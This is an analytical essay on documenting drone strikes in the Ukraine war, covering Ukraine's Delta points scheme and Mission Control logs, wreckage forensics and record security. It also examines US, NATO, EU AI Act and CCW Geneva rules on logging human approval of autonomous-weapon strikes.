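Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and the armed forces recorded each strike, according to the President of Ukraine (2026). Confirmed strikes then almost doubled from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Most of the targets were vehicles, drones, weapons and shelters. The Ukrainian news site Bigmir, citing ministry figures, reported more than 41,000 confirmed hits on people in October, including almost 24,000 deaths.

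This much video takes up little storage space. If every strike in June produced two one-minute clips at 2 megabits per second, the month's footage would take up about 6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Legal review would take more work but is still feasible. If each of the 41,000 hits on people in October had taken 20 minutes to review, about 55 reviewers working eight hours every day could have examined them all that month. A random sample of 300 would have taken one person 100 hours.

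However, the totals are far from complete. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine inflict record russian casualties in October* (2026) puts all Russian losses that month at 54,400, so about three-quarters have a confirmed drone video. The rest presumably include casualties from artillery, mines and rifles, as well as drone hits that nobody filmed properly. Mukhina's *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says his pilots count only losses verified in Delta and that the real toll is higher.

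An investigator would worry more about strikes that crews choose not to upload. A crew gains nothing by submitting a miss, and it has a strong reason to withhold a clip that shows it killed a farmer. Withholding the clip loses the crew only points that the analysts would probably have refused anyway.

Mission Control, a newer part of Delta, could reveal some of these gaps. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, ordered every drone crew to enter its drone type, launch point, route and mission in the system, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control* explains. By early March it held more than 150,000 mission reports. Unlike the points scheme, Mission Control is meant to cover every flight, including those that hit nothing.

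Suppose a battalion receives 1,000 attack drones in a month and has 250 left at the end. Its mission reports cover 700 flights, and it submits clips of 420 hits. An auditor would want to know what happened on the other 280 flights, most of which probably missed or lost their signal, and what happened to the 50 drones that have no mission report. Brave1 Market handles so many orders that the state has a delivery count that doesn't depend on the crews' reports, though it would miss drones that units buy with donations. Because the same government runs the market and the mission logs, checking one against the other would be more convincing to a Ukrainian prosecutor than to a foreign inspector.

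### What the videos leave out

The ministry's list of what crews must enter in Mission Control does not include who approved the strike or why the target was lawful. Commanders may record this elsewhere, in written orders or radio logs, but an investigator would have to find those records and match them to the right strike among 6,600 a day. Delta also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and an AI tool called Avengers picks out enemy objects in them. An investigator would want to know what the tool had suggested, so any detection that led to an attack should be stored in the same file as the video of the strike.

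A few seconds of footage can matter a great deal, as a video submitted for points in April 2026 shows. The Washington Post describes a Russian soldier in a field who notices the drone only when it has almost reached him. He throws his hands above his head and begins to run, and the picture cuts out. The next video shows him lying motionless. The newspaper could not independently verify the footage, which came from Ukraine's Spartan Brigade.

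Raised hands may mean surrender, or they may be a reflex. The law protects people who surrender only if they do not try to escape, so the man's running is also relevant. So are how long the pilot had to react and whether he could still turn the drone away. The clip preserves evidence on all of this, more than investigators had for many strikes in earlier wars. But the analysts' task was to decide whether the drone had hit its target, and a hit earns the same points whether or not the man was trying to surrender.

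The analysts already watch every clip, so they could also flag any that show raised hands, a white cloth or a man clearly too badly wounded to fight, and pass those cases to a lawyer. But crews would soon learn which clips get flagged and stop submitting them, unless they had to upload video of every strike and the uploads were checked against the number of drones they had used.

### What the points encourage

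Fedorov, who created the scheme, told the BBC: "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." If so, the points affect which targets crews attack, and not only how well they document their strikes. In autumn 2025 Ukraine doubled the reward for hitting soldiers because Russia was sending small infantry groups forward and keeping its vehicles back.

*Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) applies Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Crews may choose targets that earn many points over those that matter more in the battle, or waste drones on something another team is already attacking. One soldier complained to the BBC that units tried to claim each other's hits and deliberately struck vehicles that were already disabled.

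Striking wounded men again would be a war crime. The points scheme rewards both injuring and killing soldiers, but the BBC reports that hit and destroyed targets earn different numbers of points. If a death earns more points than a wound, a crew has a reason to strike again. A motionless body is also easier to confirm on video than a serious wound. An auditor could look for repeat strikes on the same person and check what that person was doing between them.

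The points can also favour restraint. A capture earns ten times as much as a kill, partly because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. At 12 points for a kill and 120 for a capture, a crew certain of a kill would still earn more on average by attempting a capture if the chance of success were better than one in ten. *Ready Soldier One*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for military law at West Point, argues that a points system designed within the law of armed conflict can encourage soldiers to obey that law.

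The prize works only where a capture is possible. A lone pilot whose drone has a few minutes of battery left cannot lead a soldier through a minefield, and someone on the ground has to receive him. The law still protects a soldier who has surrendered if a crew cannot collect him, but the prize does not help him. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project invites Russian soldiers to surrender to drones, and the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* discusses the legal and practical difficulties.

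Some lawyers ask whether the rewards are lawful. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* considers whether the Russian and Ukrainian programmes amount to "outlawry", which roughly means putting a price on an enemy's head. It calls the concept murky and notes that the main treaties do not mention it.

### Logging a drone that explodes

These drones carry a camera, a radio and an explosive charge, and a successful attack destroys all of them, along with any data stored only on board. The control station is therefore the natural place to keep the record, as in Gubrud and Altmann's variant for weapons that destroy themselves. The table lists the data the station could keep.

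| Stage | What the control station can record |
|---|---|
| Before launch | The drone's serial number, the pilot, the person who approved the attack and the reason |
| In flight | The picture the pilot received, the drone's position and the pilot's commands |
| Choice of target | The frame in which the pilot marked the target, the time and the software version |
| Loss of signal | The time, the last known position and the signal strength |
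| Afterwards | Footage of the result from a second drone |

Jamming can end the video record well before impact, and flying low near the target can also block the signal. To cope with signal loss, some drones can guide themselves over the last stretch after the pilot has marked a target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "last mile targeting" and treats it as a separate use of AI from a weapon that is autonomous throughout the attack.

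Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second. The pilot marks a soldier from 500 metres away, and jamming cuts the link at 300 metres. The station has video of the eight seconds after the pilot's choice, but not of the 12 seconds before the drone reaches its target. In those 12 seconds the soldier could drop his rifle and raise his hands, and the pilot could neither see it nor call off the attack. The software might also lose the soldier behind a tree and fix on somebody else.

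An investigator can still judge from the recording whether the pilot should have committed the drone from that distance, particularly if the pilot expected the link to fail. A surveillance drone overhead could show whom the attack drone hit, though probably not why it switched targets. The attack drone might also send a few numbers each second about the target it is following, because such a small message can sometimes get through interference that ruins video.

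Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries video and commands, so radio jamming can't cut the connection and the ground station can record a clear view almost to the moment of impact. Russian forces were using them against supply roads in eastern Ukraine by August 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. The cable adds weight and can snag or break.

A busy crew has little time to keep these records unless software fills in most of them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* says that heavily engaged units needed several hours to fill in and send the spreadsheets that Mission Control replaced. The station could collect the times, video and commands automatically. A person would have to enter the approver's name and reason, and if that took two minutes per approval, a crew flying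 30 attacks a day would spend an hour on it. A crew that busy would probably copy the same reason from one strike to the next.

### Evidence from wreckage

All these records depend on the attacking force's cooperation. Kallenborn proposes looking at how weapons behave in combat and examining the ones that come down. His essay proposing this draws on a longer study of drone forensics he wrote with Marcel Plichta.

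The reaction speeds and swarm behaviour he would watch for are clues to who controlled the attack, but they are harder to interpret when software guides a drone over the last stretch. If a drone follows a running man's every turn faster than a person could, this may show only that software was steering, as a person may have chosen the man half a minute earlier. It would be stronger evidence that software chose the targets if 40 drones turned towards 40 newly visible people within a second or two, because it is hard to see how pilots could have picked each of them in that time.

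A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Investigators can also trace its parts, as the weapons-tracking organisation Conflict Armament Research already does, and reconstruct how its hardware and software work. Kallenborn says that if a drone seems unable to receive remote commands, that would be strong evidence that it operated autonomously. He considers the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that it did not, but he does not think the presence of one is conclusive.

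The absence of an AI chip may not rule out autonomous targeting. Simple image recognition can run on ordinary processors, so a drone that attacks any warm, moving shape might not need a special chip. A drone with both a radio and an AI chip is harder to classify, because the same parts would suit a pilot who marks each target or software that chooses targets itself. To verify human approval, investigators would need a log entry showing that the pilot's command came before the software selected the target.

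Kallenborn says forensics is unlikely to be a cure-all. Investigators can compare a commercial drone with known components and software, but they rarely have such a reference for a military one. Military drones may also encrypt their data or self-destruct to keep information secret. The sample of wreckage is skewed, because a drone that hits its target leaves mostly fragments. The best-preserved wrecks come from drones that ran out of power, lost their signal or failed to explode, and investigators may learn little from them about how successful attacks worked.

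The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, shows why a drone's behaviour alone may not establish whether a person chose the target. Kallenborn describes a March 2021 UN report alleging that a Kargu-2 had hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. A flight log might have shown whether a person chose the target, but proof that the drone could choose one itself would not.

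The advantage of wreckage is that the attacker no longer controls it. But the enemy often does, and has its own reasons to tamper with the log or leave out inconvenient parts. Investigators would need to know who found the drone and who handled it afterwards. If the attacker had deposited a hash of the pre-attack log on the day of the strike, a neutral laboratory could check whether the enemy's copy matched, and neither side could easily change its version.

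### If the enemy gets the records

A log of who launched a drone and from where would give the enemy the same information it gives an investigator. Ukraine gives twice as many points for a Russian drone pilot as for an infantryman, and Russian commanders presumably value Ukrainian pilots highly too. The launch points and routes recorded in Mission Control could lead Russian forces to crews still in the same cellar. Many months of records would expose habits, such as when crews change shifts and how they approach a position. Adding approvers' names would put commanders at risk, including after the war if they fell into enemy hands.

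The danger comes from a captured drone or tablet, or from an intruder in the central system. Data from Mission Control is available within minutes to every level of command from the battalion upwards, so someone with a single stolen account could see a great deal if its access were too broad. The ministry says an independent assessment found that Delta still complies with all cybersecurity standards after adding new video and AI tools. That is reassuring about the design, but it can't rule out a careless user or an undiscovered flaw.

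Encryption is the obvious first protection. A control station can encrypt each record with a key that cannot decrypt it, while headquarters keeps the only key that can. An enemy who captures the station can then read only the strike files still open on the screen. But the crew can't review its own old footage, and if headquarters loses the key, investigators can't read the records either. Encryption on the drone also blocks the outside examination of wrecks that Kallenborn wants.

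If the records are kept at the control station instead of on the drone, a captured drone reveals little. But the station can store only the data it receives, and jamming blocks that data during the part of the attack that is most important to record. Storing the files on a central server protects them if shelling destroys the station, but gives hackers a single, very valuable target. Splitting the files among several stores would limit the damage from a break-in, though an investigator would then need every part to reconstruct a strike.

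Delaying the transfer of files makes stolen positions less useful. If crews move every few days, a launch point from last month is much less dangerous than one from this morning. The approver's name does not go out of date in the same way. Delay also conflicts with the purpose of Mission Control, whose users want data within minutes to plan the next attack. If a crew making 30 attacks a day kept its files for a week before sending them, one direct hit on its shelter could destroy 210 records.

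A force could avoid some of that loss by sending encrypted files to its own server immediately and, as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, giving outsiders only the hashes at first. Commanders could see the few fields they need for planning, while the names and legal reasons stayed encrypted. The force would still need enough bandwidth to send video from the front, where crews also need radio spectrum to fly their drones.

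## What national rules and the Geneva talks require states to record

No treaty requires Ukraine to document its drone strikes. It does so because commanders want the data and the state rewards confirmed hits. The main US, NATO and EU texts on AI also don't require armed forces to log a person's approval of each strike. The military texts call for human judgment and auditable software, but let each force decide what to store. Some forces have stricter practices, such as requiring commanders to file a form after a strike, as the Dutch do, but a government can change those practices on its own.

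### The Pentagon's directive and the bills in Congress

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It does require realistic testing and, for most autonomous weapons, reviews by senior officials before development and again before fielding. An investigator could learn from the resulting documents what officials knew about a weapon's faults before it entered service, but not who approved a particular attack.

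The directive also requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, one of which is that AI must be "traceable". The definition is mostly about engineering. Relevant staff must understand the technology, and its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation must be open to audit. In the farm track example, a supplier could comply by documenting which pictures it used to train the software. The principle doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the "armed person, 84 per cent" label, the image on the operator's screen or the commander's answer.

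*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report from China's state news agency that relays The Washington Post. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with external regulators. The Pentagon could still order detailed logs for its own lawyers, but it could also drop that order at the next annual review.

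The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He introduced it on 8 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee.

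A House proposal might matter more for approval records, because it covers software that is not itself a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes language that would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that helps develop targets or recommends engagements, which would include tools like Maven. The guidelines could require a force to store each recommendation with the officer's response, but the Pentagon would write them and could leave out that requirement. None of these proposals binds the armed forces unless it becomes law.

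### NATO and the 2023 declaration

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including "explainability and traceability". Under that principle, AI applications should be suitably understandable and transparent, and NATO or its members should have ways to verify them. Another principle calls for clear human responsibility. Neither mentions a record of individual strikes, and NATO set no penalty for a member that ignores the principles.

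The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding. Under it, states should make the methods, data sources and documentation behind their military AI auditable by "their relevant defense personnel". This provision covers internal audits of how the software was made, so a state could satisfy it without keeping records of individual strikes.

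Support for such voluntary commitments has been falling. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the document from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its document.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is an example of a law with an enforceable logging duty. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and regulators can demand access to them. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. The rules for high-risk systems take effect in stages,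 and the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them.

The Act is strictest about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. The required log is close to an approval record for a strike: it must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

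However, Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army used the same matching software only to select targets for strikes, the Act would not require a log. According to the preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force. International law has not added a logging requirement, although states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade.

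### The draft text in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) prepared the draft *Rolling text* (2025). Its 18 December version would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to act on them. The draft does not mention logs or specify who would receive the reports, and the duty begins only once somebody has noticed an incident.

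The draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A drone that cannot fire until a person approves the target falls outside that description, so its owner would have no duties under the draft, not even to log the approval. But outsiders cannot tell such a drone from one that can fire without approval.

In September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, partly closed this gap. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a drone with both modes counts as autonomous even while a person is approving its strikes.

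He also distinguished between two kinds of group approval. If a commander picks out a particular formation, such as six trucks on a road, she has chosen the targets herself. If she approves a class of targets, such as any armoured vehicle in a valley, the weapon selects targets within that class and counts as autonomous. A record of her exact order would often be the only way to tell which kind of approval she gave.

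### What the September report changed

The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, though the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The result made it less likely that states will be required to keep strike records.

The December draft does not include the word "traceable". Campaigners wanted it, and Stop Killer Robots argued that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without traceability. A later draft included it, since Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep the provisions on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the adopted report omits all four terms and that the United States and Russia were among the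 states that insisted on weakening the text.

Keeping the word "traceable" would not necessarily have produced logs, as the Pentagon's use of it shows. Tan, citing The Washington Post, reports that US and Russian diplomats also removed a more important provision, which called for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. This was the closest the text came to requiring human confirmation, and without such a requirement there may be no approval to record. The diplomats made the changes on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off. The US and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive.

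The clause on investigating incidents also seems to have become shorter. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, the chair says that paragraph 46 now contains only "the essence that is needed" and does not interfere in internal matters. The paragraph's position suggests that it is the investigation clause. When he presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting the following week, he mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability but no duty to keep records. The report is not legally binding, so it would not have created such a duty anyway.

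It does affirm that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. A state that accepts this should be able to explain how it knows its forces exercise both, and a log would be the obvious evidence.

### The November Review Conference

The next decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian. Russia, the United States and Israel were among the states resisting a timetable. The United Kingdom did not back the Irish statement.

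Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. A clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening the proposal's main parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night its supporters replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text on the screen at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 the prohibitions had been removed, and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

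The Geneva talks ended on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

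To create a binding duty to log strikes through the CCW, the experts would have to include it in their text by consensus and recommend a binding protocol. The parties would then have to adopt the protocol, also by consensus, and it would bind only the states that accepted it. Russia or the United States could block the process at any stage before that last one. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to look elsewhere. Governments negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. Willing states could put a logging duty into a similar treaty fairly quickly, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined either ban.

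### The argument that existing law is enough

At the preparatory meeting in September (UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Russia's delegate argued that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that nobody had given a convincing reason for further restrictions. He added that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control matters for compliance but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The United States also prefers voluntary norms, with each state imposing its own controls.

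This position is more reasonable for records than its critics tend to admit. States already have to investigate suspected war crimes, which requires evidence, so they already have a legal reason to keep it. A treaty drafted for armed aircraft might make little sense for a swarm, a mine or a drone that loses its link, and states would have to reach consensus again to change it. Detailed logs could also endanger crews if the enemy captured them. And a state willing to lie about its strikes could falsify its logs, while honest armies bore the burden of complying.

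Türkiye raised the most specific concerns. In a statement on 4 September, its delegate said that the agreed text must not be read as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon, or the sharing of source code, training data or proprietary technology. He also noted that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. A logging treaty could meet most of these concerns, since a strike file can be useful without the source code. But it would conflict with Türkiye's wider view that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

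### The argument for binding rules

States on the other side reply that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions and did not anticipate automated targeting. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open questions.

Their case is particularly strong for records. A duty to investigate does not ensure that anyone kept the evidence. At Hawija, the Dutch detachment broke no treaty by saving only short clips. A general duty to keep the evidence would have to apply before the strike, because afterwards the force knows which files could embarrass it.

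A binding international rule would also require both sides in a conflict to keep records. Without one, an army that logs every approval spends money and gives its critics material, while an enemy that logs nothing can deny everything. Under a shared duty, a missing file becomes a reason for suspicion. National rules cannot impose that duty on an enemy, and a new minister can rewrite them.

Dishonest states could still falsify their logs. Without outside checks, a duty to keep records would mostly improve the files of states that already investigate in good faith. That would help victims in those countries, though, because some of the evidence their lawyers need has been lost through carelessness.

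### What a logging duty would have to specify

Negotiators could start from the four parts of the EU's civilian rule.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A possible rule for strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Events over the system's lifetime | Every approval, refusal and weapon release, with the minutes after impact |
| Retention | At least six months | Ten years, and longer once anyone reports civilian harm |
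| Access | Regulators, on a reasoned request | National investigators at once; an outside body receives hashes first and chosen fields later |
| Sanction | Fines on companies | A missing file counts against the state, and the weapon needs a new review |

The rule's scope would be the hardest part to settle. It would have to apply to remotely operated weapons as well as autonomous ones, or a state could avoid it by declaring that a person approves every strike. It would also have to work when one approval covers several attacks, which the December draft allows if the commander limits the kinds of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.

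Suppose a commander lets a group of drones attack up to six armoured vehicles within three hours, in an area of 20 square kilometres. A log of human approvals would contain only the commander's order, but an investigator needs a record of the order, its limits and each attack, which makes seven entries if the drones carry out all six attacks. If the log shows a seventh attack, or one in the fourth hour, she can prove a violation without watching any video. To show that one of the vehicles was actually a tractor, she also needs the sensor data.

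Ten years is a guess at a workable minimum retention period. Records kept for only the EU's six months would have been useless to the Hawija inquiry. The period would have to restart for any file that becomes part of a court case.

A treaty could require a fresh legal review of any type of weapon with unexplained gaps in its records, and suspend its use against people until the review is finished. This makes more sense than fining an army, because the state would be paying itself. Few governments would stop using a weapon in the middle of a war, so the suspension might work only between wars. National law could also punish individuals, by making it an offence to order a strike while knowing that the recorder was off.

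### Exchanging sealed records voluntarily

States that want such a rule can act before 2028. The December draft already encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. A few of the 50 states in the Irish-led group could extend this voluntary sharing to strike records, using a common format and the kind of intermediary that Altmann proposed for storing hashes.

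States could begin with exercises, where nobody is killed and the footage contains few secrets. For example, five states could each deposit a hash for every engagement in a year of training. At the end of the year, each state's partners would pick 20 of its records at random and ask to see the time of approval, the approver's role and the time of release. Twenty records are too few to catch occasional cheating, but the check would test the equipment and show how often links fail, clocks drift and crews forget to enter a reason.

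The partners could later review real strikes, starting with cases more than a year old. They would have to choose the files themselves, because a state that chose its own would open only the ones that made it look careful. A state could also stop sending hashes after a bad strike. If hashes were due on a fixed daily schedule, the partners would notice the gap, but they could only ask about it.

The first members would probably be states that already investigate their own strikes, so the exchange would reveal little about the forces that worry outsiders most. It could still give the expert group tested formats and real error rates before the group decides what kind of instrument to recommend. It would also fit Russia's view that each state should choose its own methods of control, since a state could join or leave without accepting any new law.
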